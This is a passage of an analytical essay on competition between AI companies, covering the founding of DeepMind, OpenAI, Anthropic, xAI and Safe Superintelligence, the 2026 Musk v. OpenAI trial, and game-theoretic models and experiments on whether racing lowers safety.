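Belfield's claim that the races hastened the danger also depends on what would have happened without them. If the United States had not built an atomic bomb during the war, it might have done so afterwards, though probably with less money. The Soviets would have had no American design to steal. His estimate of a decade is possible, but it is a guess that nobody can check.

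### Checking on the rival

Technical evidence settled what weapons the Soviet Union had in both 1949 and 1961. Physics Today reports that the first Soviet atomic test might have stayed secret if the Americans had not set up a system in time to detect distant explosions. In 1961, satellites showed that most of the supposed Soviet missiles did not exist. Not finding them was informative because the satellites had covered the places where they could be. When the Allies searched for a German bomb, they had no comparable way to tell what they had missed.

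Analysts could count missile launchers in satellite photographs, but the photographs could not have shown that Soviet physicists were only studying whether a hydrogen bomb was feasible. To learn that, the United States would have needed a source inside the Soviet programme, like the one the Soviets had in the Manhattan Project, Klaus Fuchs.

Evidence also has to reach people who can act on it. Belfield recommends that experts make sure they are in a race before joining one, and be suspicious when officials insist on secrecy. The missile gap supports this advice, because most of the people at RAND working to close it could not see the evidence that it did not exist. Publishing the truth also has risks. In October 1961 an American official announced that the United States was well ahead, and Belfield thinks this humiliated Khrushchev and may have contributed to the Cuban missile crisis a year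 later.

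## 2010 to 2026: AI companies founded to get ahead of one another

The founders of the AI companies could watch their rivals directly, because they went to the same parties, invested in each other's companies and hired each other's staff. They still misjudged how close their rivals were to AGI. A company that one group founded out of caution often became another group's reason to found its own.

### DeepMind and the quarrel with Larry Page

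Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build AGI, when few researchers considered that a sensible aim. They worried about the technology, though they had no rival to beat. In a 2011 interview, Legg ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, slightly ahead of an engineered pathogen, and gave even odds of human-level AI by 2028. Google bought the company in 2014 and agreed to set up an ethics board.

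Musk had invested in DeepMind, by his own account to keep an eye on AI rather than to make money, and he distrusted its new owner, Google. He testified in his lawsuit against OpenAI in April 2026 that he had once asked Larry Page, Google's co-founder, what would happen if AI wiped out all humans. According to the testimony printed in Dawn's *Musk says OpenAI owes its takeoff to his connections*, Page answered that this would be fine so long as AI survived, and called Musk a "speciesist" for caring more about people. Musk told the court that OpenAI existed because of that insult.

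This account comes from Musk, and it helped his case. He placed the conversation in 2015, according to Roytburg (2026) in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, but his biographer Walter Isaacson dates it to 2013, before Google owned DeepMind. If Isaacson is right, Musk waited two years to act on it. In both versions, Page appealed to the distant future, with its digital minds, and Musk sided with human beings.

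### "A Manhattan Project for AI"

On 25 May 2015, Altman emailed Musk to ask whether Y Combinator should start "a Manhattan Project for AI" (Internal Tech Emails, *Elon Musk and OpenAI*). He thought they could get many of the best fifty or so researchers, and he promised to "aggressively support all regulation". He named Google as the rival but did not say why Google would be worse. A month later he proposed that the new organisation aim to build general AI before anyone else and use it for "individual empowerment", because spreading the technology widely seemed safest to him. Under his proposal, five people, including himself and Musk, would decide what was good for the world when this was unclear.

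Altman and Musk had also been discussing an open letter on regulating AI. Altman now suggested holding it until the new organisation was under way. He may have thought the letter would carry more weight if it came from people who were building AI, but the delay meant they would join the race before asking for rules.

Google's lead would have kept an ordinary start-up out of the field. Altman testified that he almost stayed out because Google seemed so far ahead, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*. On the day OpenAI launched in December 2015, Musk told the staff that they were "outmanned and outgunned by a ridiculous margin" but had right on their side.

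At first, the labs competed mostly for people. Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make counteroffers to everyone at OpenAI, and the day after the launch OpenAI raised the founding team's salaries from $175,000 to $275,000. The new salaries were still low for the field. Wojciech Zaremba, one of the founders, had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook. The founding researchers also got shares in Y Combinator, but money is a poor explanation of why they joined.

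In February 2016 Musk wrote in an email, which OpenAI (2024) later published, that the chance of DeepMind "creating a deep mind" was growing every year. He guessed that it would probably pass 10 per cent within two or three years but might not pass 50 per cent. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, replied the same day that nobody could build such an AI yet because the field lacked key ideas. Three days later, in a message about salaries, Musk said that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that it would be very bad news if the company won, given its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

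DeepMind did not build AGI in those three years, which is consistent with a forecast of a little over 10 per cent. But Musk had also written that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors", a rule that would make any rival look close. Frisch and Peierls had reasoned similarly about Germany. The rule is sensible if overestimating a rival costs only money, but less sensible if it makes everyone hurry to build something dangerous.

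Another email in the court record, sent to Musk in January 2016, warned that publishing AI research openly, as OpenAI had promised, might increase the danger. Sutskever agreed in part, writing that if safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, openness would help somebody unscrupulous with a lot of hardware. He proposed sharing less as AGI approached but thought sharing everything was useful for recruitment in the meantime, and Musk replied "Yup".

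### The dispute over control

By 2017 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that AGI would take far more computing power than donations could buy. In July Sutskever told Musk that OpenAI had 600 graphics processors, the chips used to train AI, and estimated that one of Google's two AI laboratories had about 100,000. He expected that in as little as four years a single overnight experiment with the right algorithm might have a real chance of producing AGI. He thought researchers would need another two to four years to find that algorithm, which put AGI between 2023 and 2025. He also expected robotics to be "completely solved" within three years, which was much too optimistic.

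Musk and the other founders agreed that OpenAI needed a for-profit company, and Musk also mentioned China's new AI plan as a possible reason to change course. They could not agree on who should run the company. Musk wanted to be chief executive, with more than half of the shares and control at the start. He said his control would soon shrink, and described a board of sixteen on which he would have a quarter of the influence. Altman testified that Musk would not sign a contract making his control temporary, according to Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026). Altman also said that when the other founders asked Musk what would happen if he died, Musk replied that control might pass to his children.

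On 20 September Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another founder, wrote to Musk that OpenAI's goal was "to avoid an AGI dictatorship". They shared his fear that Hassabis could create one, so they thought it was a bad idea to set up a company in which Musk could become a dictator himself. They were using the argument for founding OpenAI against Musk, who had provided much of its funding. That argument gives a reason to keep AGI from someone who might misuse it, but it does not establish who should have it. They also admitted that they had nearly accepted his terms because they had let the thought of "financial return 2–3 years down the line" guide them.

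Musk ended the talks within ten minutes. In January 2018 he wrote that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google". Andrej Karpathy, who had left OpenAI to direct AI at Tesla, advised him that continuing to publish research without being able to compete seriously might be "making things worse", because Google could copy every advance.

Brockman wanted a major expansion instead. He told Musk, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and proposed that OpenAI adopt a "better red than dead" outlook and refuse to destroy the world in a close race. Compton had taken the same view about the Nazis in 1942. But Brockman's proposal was part of a plan to grow OpenAI from about 40 people to 900 in four years. He believed that a company could race without being reckless, and he expected OpenAI to solve safety "at least in broad strokes" within three years.

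Musk left OpenAI's board in February 2018. According to OpenAI (2024), he said that Google needed a relevant competitor and that he would build one inside Tesla. That December he put OpenAI's chance of being relevant beside Google at "0%. Not 1%" unless it changed dramatically. He added that it needed billions of dollars a year, and OpenAI soon began raising billions from Microsoft. In 2022 it released ChatGPT, and Google had to catch up. OpenAI did not slow down, although it was no longer true that Google would otherwise be alone in front.

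### What the founders wrote about money

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024, accusing Altman and Brockman of breaking its promise to remain a nonprofit. The trial, which began in Oakland, California, in April 2026, produced better evidence of founders' motives than is usually available.

The most striking came from Brockman's private notes, which the judge had quoted in an order that January. *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Brockman wrote in September 2017: "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" He thought accepting Musk's terms would ruin both the founders' "ability to choose" and "the economics". In November, after he and Altman had assured Musk that OpenAI would stay a nonprofit, he wrote that if they became a for-profit company three months later, "then it was a lie". He soon added that "it would be nice to be making the billions". Yet in the January email about the danger of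 racing, he told Musk that OpenAI should try its best to remain a nonprofit.

Brockman wrote the notes for himself, which makes them more credible than anything he or his opponents said in court. They are evidence that he wanted to be rich and that he worried about who would control AGI, sometimes in the same entry. OpenAI opened its for-profit arm in March 2019, sixteen months after the meeting with Musk rather than three. Newsday reported that Brockman told the court his stake was worth nearly $30 billion and that he had invested none of his own money.

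Altman defended the for-profit company as the only way to raise enough money, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). This is plausible because OpenAI had raised less than $140 million in total donations, and Musk himself had said it needed billions every year. If Altman was right, the race with Google created the need for investors, who expect a return whether or not Google is ahead.

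Musk had a commercial interest too. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) reports that he argued the only way to stop AI from "killing us all" was to keep it away from anyone trying to make money from it, then acknowledged that his own AI company, xAI, was for profit. OpenAI also says that in 2017 he justified his demand for a majority stake by saying he needed to accumulate $80 billion for a city on Mars. If he did say so, a vision of humanity's far future was one of his reasons for wanting the money, though the claim comes from his opponents.

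On 18 May a nine-person advisory jury found, after less than two hours, that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed his claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). As Fortune (2026) points out, the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had broken its promises, so the verdict did not settle whose account of the founding was true. Musk said he would appeal, but DW reported that the judge thought this might be difficult because timing was a question of fact.

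### The promise to assist a rival

In April 2018, two months after Musk left, OpenAI published a Charter promising that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start assisting it. A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI said it made the promise because a race late in the development of AGI might leave no time for safety precautions.

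The Manhattan Project had no such stopping condition. The promise also partly answers the complaint that a new company only adds another competitor, because OpenAI committed to drop out at the most dangerous moment. But in the same document OpenAI said that advocacy alone would not give it enough influence and that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", so it had to keep racing until a trustworthy rival was about to win.

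The wording left OpenAI to judge whether a rival shared its values and how likely that rival was to succeed. It also assumed one clear leader. If three companies are each a year or two from AGI, the Charter gives no guidance on which to help, and each can regard the other two as the reason to continue. By the time of the trial, investors valued OpenAI at $852 billion, and much of that value would presumably disappear if the company kept its promise and gave up the race.

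*Planning for AGI and beyond* (February 2023) restated OpenAI's promise to assist a rival and its cap on investors' returns, which was meant to remove the temptation to release something catastrophic. OpenAI gave up the cap when it restructured in 2025. Altman (2026) published five principles in *Our principles* two days before Musk took the stand, and the promise is not among them. He wrote instead that he expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious problems before going further.

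Euronews (2026) concluded that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project. It inferred this from the commitment's absence from the new principles, but Altman did not withdraw the Charter. In those principles, OpenAI promises to be open about when and why its principles change, yet it does not explain why it left out the best-known one. The replacement is broader in that it covers problems no single company can solve, but it is much vaguer, with no trigger and no commitment to stop competing.

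### Anthropic, xAI and Safe Superintelligence

In late 2020 Dario Amodei, OpenAI's head of research, left with his sister Daniela and several colleagues, and they founded Anthropic the next year. He later said that it was unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision and better to carry out one's own. Anthropic has given two reasons for building frontier models. In 2023 it said that some safety problems appear only in very capable systems, so researchers need such systems to study them. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, it argued that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have developers focused on safety at the frontier than to leave it to others. Anthropic called this a bet in the same document and acknowledged that a wiser and better coordinated civilisation would probably develop AI with more caution and less commercial pressure.

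Anthropic did once hold back at a commercial cost. It had a first version of Claude in spring 2022, before ChatGPT existed, but used it for safety research instead of releasing it. It released Claude in March 2023, after ChatGPT had set off the rush that Anthropic had been reluctant to start. A few weeks later TechCrunch reported on a fundraising document in which Anthropic argued for hurrying, the kind of argument that attracts investors. Anthropic told them that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for anyone to catch.

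Musk founded xAI in March 2023, the same month he signed an open letter asking all laboratories to pause training the most powerful models for six months. He wanted xAI to be a third competitor alongside Google and the partnership between OpenAI and Microsoft. He argued that an AI that sought the truth above all would find humanity too interesting to destroy. Nobody has tested that idea, and it is not obvious why curiosity about people would protect them. Musk had earlier helped start OpenAI because he distrusted the company leading in AI, and he started xAI for the same reason after OpenAI took the lead.

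Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence a month later with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They named no rival in their founding statement. They planned to make only one product, a safe superintelligence, so that short-term commercial pressure could not affect the work. This addressed a problem Sutskever had admitted to in 2017, that the prospect of financial returns had distorted his judgement. But they also planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible while always keeping safety ahead, and they did not explain how they would know whether safety was ahead.

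| Company | Rival the founders named | How near they thought the technology was | What they said about the future |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind (2010) | None | Legg in 2011: even odds of human-level AI by 2028 | AI as the century's greatest risk |
| OpenAI (2015) | Google, including DeepMind | Brockman in 2018: AGI possible within ten years | Benefit to "humanity as a whole" |
| Anthropic (2021) | Less careful developers in general | In 2023: an impact like the industrial revolution's, perhaps within a decade | "Long-term benefit of humanity", in its legal purpose |
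| xAI (2023) | OpenAI with Microsoft, and Google | Musk in 2023: superintelligence in five or six years | The "fate of civilization", in a text to Altman |
| Safe Superintelligence (2024) | None | Sutskever in 2025: roughly five to twenty years | Nothing about later generations in its founding statement |

Hardly any of this reasoning depends on longtermism. The founders talked about humanity and civilisation, but in the published OpenAI emails they did not appeal to the number of people who might live later. The dangers they named, dictatorship and extinction, would harm people already alive. Anthropic's legal purpose comes closest to an appeal to the far future, but its phrase "long-term" could mean only a few decades.

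### Whether a careful newcomer helps

Each of these companies was a new competitor, and none of the earlier ones withdrew. Altman had proposed OpenAI so that Google would not be first, but OpenAI made Google hurry. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said of Google that he wanted people to know that "we made them dance". In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT appeared, Google combined its two AI laboratories.

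Even the warnings about AGI may have encouraged people to build it. Altman wrote in 2023 that perhaps no one had done more to speed up AGI than Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had spent two decades warning about its dangers. He said Yudkowsky had interested many people in the subject, helped DeepMind find funding, and been critical to the decision to start OpenAI.

Suppose a careful newcomer has probability *q* of building AGI first. Its AI would cause a catastrophe with probability *c*, and a careless company's AI with the higher probability *u*. The extra competition adds *d* to the risk whoever wins. Without the newcomer, the risk is *u*. With it, the risk is *q*(*c* + *d*) + (1 − *q*)(*u* + *d*), which simplifies to *u* − *q*(*u* − *c*) + *d*. The newcomer therefore makes the world safer only if *q*(*u* − *c*) is greater than *d*. If it has a one in five chance of winning and its care would cut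 the risk from 20 per cent to 10, the benefit is 2 percentage points. If the added competition raises the risk by more than that, the company should not have entered.

Amodei answers that a company can improve how the others behave. He calls this a "race to the top", in which a leader sets an example and competitors copy it because customers and employees come to expect it. In the calculation, if the example lowers the other companies' risk by *s*, the benefit grows by (1 − *q*)*s*. With *s* at 5 percentage points, that adds 4 points to the original 2. A company that will probably not win does more good by influencing the others than through its own chance of being first, so it has less need to be first, though it must stay close enough for the others to notice its example.

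There is some evidence of such influence. In September 2023, Anthropic published a safety framework, a set of rules on which tests and safeguards its models need. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own within eight months, though the companies have since changed them. But the British government had asked the leading developers for safety policies before its AI summit in November 2023, and outside researchers had been developing the idea of such frameworks. Anthropic probably sped up their adoption, but the other companies might have adopted them anyway.

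The newcomers also took people from their rivals. Musk testified that Page never spoke to him again after he recruited Sutskever from Google. Such moves may not weaken the objection, even though a researcher who leaves no longer works for the rival. If the people most worried about safety leave together, as they did for Anthropic, the company they leave has fewer of them to resist a hasty decision. Most of the money a newcomer raises also pays for computers and salaries that the field would not otherwise have had.

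The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who testified for Musk, said that the "winner take all" struggle over AI was threatening humanity, according to SecurityWeek. Musk's side paid him $5,000 an hour, but he had made similar arguments for years. His warning also applied to Musk's own AI company, xAI. eWeek's *Stuart Russell’s 'Tension' Warning Shows the Gap in Musk’s OpenAI Case* notes that he described a tension between pursuing AGI and safety but did not show that OpenAI had broken any particular founding promise.

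The calculation depends on numbers that nobody knows, especially how much each newcomer speeds up the rest. The case for entering was stronger in 2015, when Google had a large lead and no serious competitor, than for later companies. By 2023 several well-funded laboratories were already racing, so one more probably added less speed, but it also had less chance of winning and was less needed as a counterweight. There is better evidence that newcomers accelerated the race than that they made it safer, because the acceleration after ChatGPT is plain, while the improvement in standards has other possible causes.

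### Whether the companies would slow down together

Several company heads have said that they would prefer a slower race. At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every other company and country paused too, and he said he thought so. Amodei said at Davos that he would also like more time. He thought that he and Hassabis could agree to slow down if it were only the two of them, but not while Chinese developers were close behind. In his principles of that April, Altman allowed for stopping until serious problems were solved, but he did not say whether OpenAI would stop if its competitors did not.

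If these men mean what they say, they are in the trust dilemma that Katzke and Futerman described. But it is easy to promise restraint on a condition that nobody expects to be met. Musk was starting xAI when he signed the 2023 letter asking for a pause, and he later said he had known it would be futile.

Altman has another explanation for why restraint is difficult. On his blog in April 2026 he wrote that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that "makes people do crazy things", and that the remedy is for nobody to have the ring. He proposes giving the technology to as many people as possible. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* observes that he does not mention the other way to spread power, through many competing providers. In 2015 he had wanted a competitor to Google for much the same reason. Giving millions of people access to an AI leaves one company in charge of building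 it, so it does not address the danger that Sutskever and Brockman had raised with Musk.

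## 2013 to 2026: models and experiments on whether rivalry alone lowers safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which teams benefit from being reckless, even when they know exactly how dangerous it is. Greg Brockman, by contrast, believed in 2018 that a company could race without being reckless. After the paper appeared, researchers changed the model's rules, and a few ran experiments to see how people would act in similar races.

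### A race in which teams choose how careful to be

In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first AI. Each has a capability *c*, representing its skill and resources, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and a maximum *µ*. Each then chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. If the winner chose safety level *s*, its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*. The other teams' precautions don't affect this risk because those teams never finish their AIs.

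A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the "enmity" between the teams. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. In these terms, Compton had an enmity below 1, because he would rather have accepted Nazi rule than risk the end of humanity.

The maximum capability *µ* determines how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score. That outweighs any difference in skill if *µ* is below 1, but often doesn't if *µ* is 5.

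Armstrong and colleagues look for an equilibrium, a set of choices that no team would want to change on its own. The simplest case is one in which nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. All teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount *ε*:

- Its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*. Winning is worth *s* on average and losing is worth *s*(1 − *e*), a difference of *se*, so the team gains *εse*/*µ*.
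- If it wins, its AI is more likely to cause a disaster, by *ε*. It wins with probability 1/*n*, so the team loses *ε*/*n*.

In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, which gives *s* = *µ*/(*en*), or complete safety if that comes to more than 1.

With two teams, *µ* = 1 and *e* = 1, each team chooses a safety level of 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. Each team wins half the time and avoids disaster in half of its wins, so its expected payoff is 0.25. If one team cut its safety to 0.4, it would win 59.5 per cent of the time, but its payoff would fall to 0.238. If it raised its safety to 0.6, it would win only 40.5 per cent of the time, and its payoff would fall to 0.243.

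Both teams would do much better if both chose complete safety, which would give each a payoff of 0.5. But if only one did, the other could cut its safety to 0.8, win 68 per cent of the time and raise its payoff to 0.544. Both teams understand the risk and would prefer a safe race, but neither can make the race safe alone.

### More teams, more enmity, more knowledge

The formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give these chances of disaster:

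| Race | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5, *µ* = 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 1, *µ* = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

Adding teams usually raises the danger. Each team becomes less likely to win, so its own carelessness is less likely to cause a disaster, while a small gain in speed is worth as much as before. Each team therefore has more reason to trade safety for speed. Enmity between teams also raises the danger, because it makes losing worse.

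A team that knows only its own capability chooses a safety level of *s* = *c*/(*e*(*n* − 1) + 1), up to a maximum of 1. Strong teams can be careful because they will probably win anyway, while weak teams take more risk.

If every team's capability is public, the leader's safety level, *s*, depends on its lead over the second team, *Δ*. To overtake, the second team must set its safety at least *Δ* below the leader's. Its expected payoff would then be at most *s* − *Δ*, compared with *s*(1 − *e*) if it lets the leader win, where *e* is the enmity between the teams. It therefore stays behind only if *s* is no higher than *Δ*/*e*. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.2, the highest safety level at which the leader stays ahead is 0.2, which gives an 80 per cent chance of disaster.

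However, public knowledge can be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and skill matters little, as the third row of the table shows. More teams can also be safer if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. With *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 5, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3 per cent to about 1.3 per cent, because a weak team that takes risks rarely wins against four rivals.

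The teams in this model are never wrong about one another, but its formula can be used to estimate the effect of a mistake. If a team with an enmity of 1 is ahead by 0.5 but believes that its lead is only 0.1, it will choose a safety level of 0.1 instead of 0.5, and the chance of disaster will rise from 50 to 90 per cent. Musk's rule of overestimating competitors would therefore make this race more dangerous.

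### What the teams care about

The model's payoffs depend only on who succeeds and whether there is a disaster, not on future generations. If the model is roughly right, teams will cut corners in the way described even if they aren't longtermists and care only about their own lives and profits.

Concern for the far future could still change the result through enmity, which is how bad a team thinks losing to a rival would be, divided by how bad it thinks a disaster would be. Suppose a team values its own success at 100, a rival's at 50 and a disaster at 0, so that its enmity is 0.5. If it adds 900 to the value of either team's success, to count the later generations who would never exist after a disaster, its enmity falls to 0.05 and it becomes more careful. This works only if the team believes those generations would do equally well under the rival. If it thinks the rival would ruin their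 future too, its enmity stays high.

The model also does not separate fear of a rival from commercial motives. A team may have high enmity because it expects the rival to become a dictator or because it would lose the market, and *e* is the same in both cases. The commercial pressure would exist even if nobody expected AGI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that a company that delays a release for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors.

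The model makes two other assumptions that matter for AI companies. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that it gives every firm a payoff of zero after a disaster, as if a disaster hurt them all equally. If most of the harm fell on outsiders, as the iodine from Hanford did, a company would have less reason to be careful than the model assumes. The model also doesn't represent time. Teams choose once, so it cannot show whether people take more risks because they think the technology is near.

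### Luck, laggards and the length of the race

In *Racing to the Precipice*, even a tiny lead guarantees victory. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states, using a number *m* to measure how "decisive" the race is. A lead of 0.1 wins about 52 per cent of the time when *m* is 1 and about 99 per cent of the time when *m* is 50.

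If the race is mostly luck, cutting safety hardly improves a state's chances of winning, so both states are careful however much they dislike each other. Public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge only when small leads matter a lot. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with an enmity of 0.9, public knowledge becomes more dangerous when *m* rises above about 6, the point at which a lead of 0.1 wins about 65 per cent of the time. When luck matters more than that, learning about the rival makes the race safer on balance, because the two sides may discover that one is far ahead.

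They also suggest that people who expect rapid progress will tend to think the race is decisive. If so, that expectation could lower safety even if beliefs about the rival stayed the same. This suggestion concerns how to apply the model and is not one of its results.

Their historical examples are less convincing. They say the Trinity test put speed before safety because Teller still feared that it might ignite the atmosphere, but by Bethe's account Teller had soon been reassured. They also explain the missile gap as the behaviour of a country that believed it was behind. But that belief was mistaken, and the players in this model do not make systematic mistakes about each other.

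*Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, models a race over time in which each side can use a new technology at once or wait until it understands the risks better. If the two sides are only moderately hostile, or the one behind is weak, the laggard does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. If they are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close, it cuts corners to have a chance of winning, and the danger falls if it draws level. Research that makes the technology safer can fail to reduce the danger, because a side may respond by using a riskier version than it would otherwise have dared to.

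*The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) presents a related model in which a leader can sometimes prevent a race by sharing other discoveries with a laggard that agrees not to pursue the dangerous technology. When the rewards for being first are high, this works only for some gaps between the two.

*To regulate or not* (2019), by the computer scientist The Anh Han and colleagues, considers the length of a race. In its model, careful developers pay for precautions and move more slowly, while careless ones bear the risks they create. The race takes a set number of steps, so one can compare a near finish with a distant one. When few steps remain, the prize for finishing first is large compared with what developers can earn on the way, and a small head start is worth more. Of these models, this one comes closest to testing imminence directly, but it varies the actual length of the race,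 not developers' beliefs about it.

### Models in which companies can stop

In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), Fudenberg and Koh begin with Hassabis's and Amodei's remarks at Davos about slowing down together, and ask when two companies that want only profit would stop. In their model, each company keeps advancing its technology until it decides to stop for good. Advancing raises its own profits and lowers its rival's, but brings a growing risk of a disaster that would end both companies' profits forever.

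A company keeps advancing as long as the percentage gain in profit from doing so is greater than the risk of disaster over the same period. In one example, this gain is the sum of the growth in the technology's value, which is 0.3 in one of the paper's graphs, and the gain from taking market share from an equal rival, which is 0.5. Both companies would stop when the disaster rate reached 0.3 if market share didn't depend on being ahead, but with competition for market share they may continue until the rate reaches 0.8.

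The numbers are only illustrative, but the example shows how profit can lead a company to accept danger even without a race, and how a race can add to that danger. The rivalry is commercial, so the example still doesn't separate the profit motive from the fear that a worse actor will win.

If each company can see immediately when the other stops, the race has a limit, because a company that stops knows its rival will notice and stop too. If the delay in finding out is long enough, both may keep going until disaster is certain.

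In an extension of the model, each company thinks its rival might be a type that never stops racing. The paper uses "trust" to mean a company's belief that its rival is not this type. When trust is low enough, both companies race until disaster in every equilibrium, although both are rational and would rather stop together. A mistaken belief about a rival is enough to cause the disaster, even if neither company hates the other or cares about the far future. Amodei describes a similar problem when he worries about Chinese developers.

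The economists Fudenberg and Koh returned to the question in September 2026 with *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, after Amodei had called for slowing AI development to give safety research time to catch up. In their model, companies can pause and restart development, safety research advances at a steady rate, and disaster becomes possible when the best AI gets ahead of that research. If the risk of disaster is low, the companies race. If it is high, they keep pace with safety research out of self-interest. In between, two companies with the same technology and profits may race or hold back, depending on what each expects of the other.

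In this model, a smaller danger can produce more reckless behaviour because it gives the companies less reason to hold back. Secrecy makes restraint harder, because a company that hides its best AI models can build up a lead before its rival responds. The companies consider only the profits they would lose in a disaster, and restraint would be easier if they also cared about harm to others.

Other recent models differ on how far danger restrains a race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that if the winner's advantage is large enough, the players race no matter how terrible the shared catastrophe would be. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. The outcome depends largely on whether a player who holds back can expect the other to do the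 same, or would just let the other win.

The idea that more competitors make matters worse has more support. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), the political scientist Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues showed that dividing an industry among more companies shifts a fixed pool of resources towards speed. Like the others, this result comes from a model, and nobody has measured enmity or decisiveness in a real AI company.

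### Does competition make people behave worse?

Experiments can at least show whether people respond to competition as the models assume. In the largest, *Competition and moral behavior* (2023), Huber, Dreber and colleagues asked many research teams to design a test of whether competition makes people act less morally. They ran 45 of the designs online and randomly assigned 18,123 participants to them. Across all the designs combined, competition made people act slightly less morally on average.

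The results varied between designs by much more than chance differences between samples would explain, so a researcher who had run only one of these experiments could have reached a different conclusion. The pooled result is good evidence that competition can worsen behaviour a little even when nobody is thinking about AGI or the far future. It doesn't show how large the effect would be in a company, where the stakes are far higher and many people share each decision.

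Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested the choice between speed and safety by having pairs of people play companies competing in a technological race. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and analysed the choices of 338 in 172 pairs.

In every round, each player chose Safe or Unsafe. Safe moved a player forward by 1 step and Unsafe by 1.5. Unsafe also earned more, with 2.4 units against a Safe opponent compared with 1 for Safe. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later one. The player ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players shared the prize.

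A winner could still lose everything in a "setback". The more often the player had chosen Unsafe, the higher the chance of this, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

| Maximum risk of a setback | People analysed | Average share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

The researchers had predicted that people would choose Unsafe less often at 90 per cent than at 60 per cent, but the two groups differed by only 0.03 of a standard deviation. A 10 per cent group, added later, chose Unsafe more often than the other two by about a third of a standard deviation. The researchers had also predicted that people's attitudes to risk, measured beforehand with a choice between gambles, would influence how often they chose Unsafe, but found no significant effect.

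Players may have chosen Unsafe so often partly because doing it just once could greatly raise their average payoff. Suppose a race lasts nine rounds and the opponent always plays Safe. A player who also always plays Safe earns 9 units plus half the prize, for a total of 59. A player who chooses Unsafe once wins the whole prize and finishes with 110.4 units. Even in the most dangerous group, the chance of losing them is only 10 per cent, so the average payoff is about 99 units. In the terms of Emery-Xu and colleagues, this race is as decisive as possible, because a lead of half a step is enough to win.

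After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns and found that the clearest was people's tendency to follow their opponents. In one of the simpler analyses, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high after the opponent had done so. This fits the idea that carelessness spreads but does not prove that one player's choice caused the other's, because both had been reacting to each other since the start.

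The evidence for the title's claim that falling behind drives unsafe development is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, those further ahead were less likely to choose Unsafe next, but this result was barely statistically significant in one analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction.

The experiment also cannot show that rivalry alone lowers safety, because nobody played without a rival for comparison. Players risked only their own winnings, so their choices show how willing they were to gamble, not whether they would endanger others. They all knew that their opponent was real and how the race would end, so the groups did not differ in their beliefs about a rival or a deadline.

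### Language models and role-players

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game. In the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, compared with 56 per cent for people. Instructions that described the company's executive as very willing to take risks, instead of very cautious, raised the share of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model.

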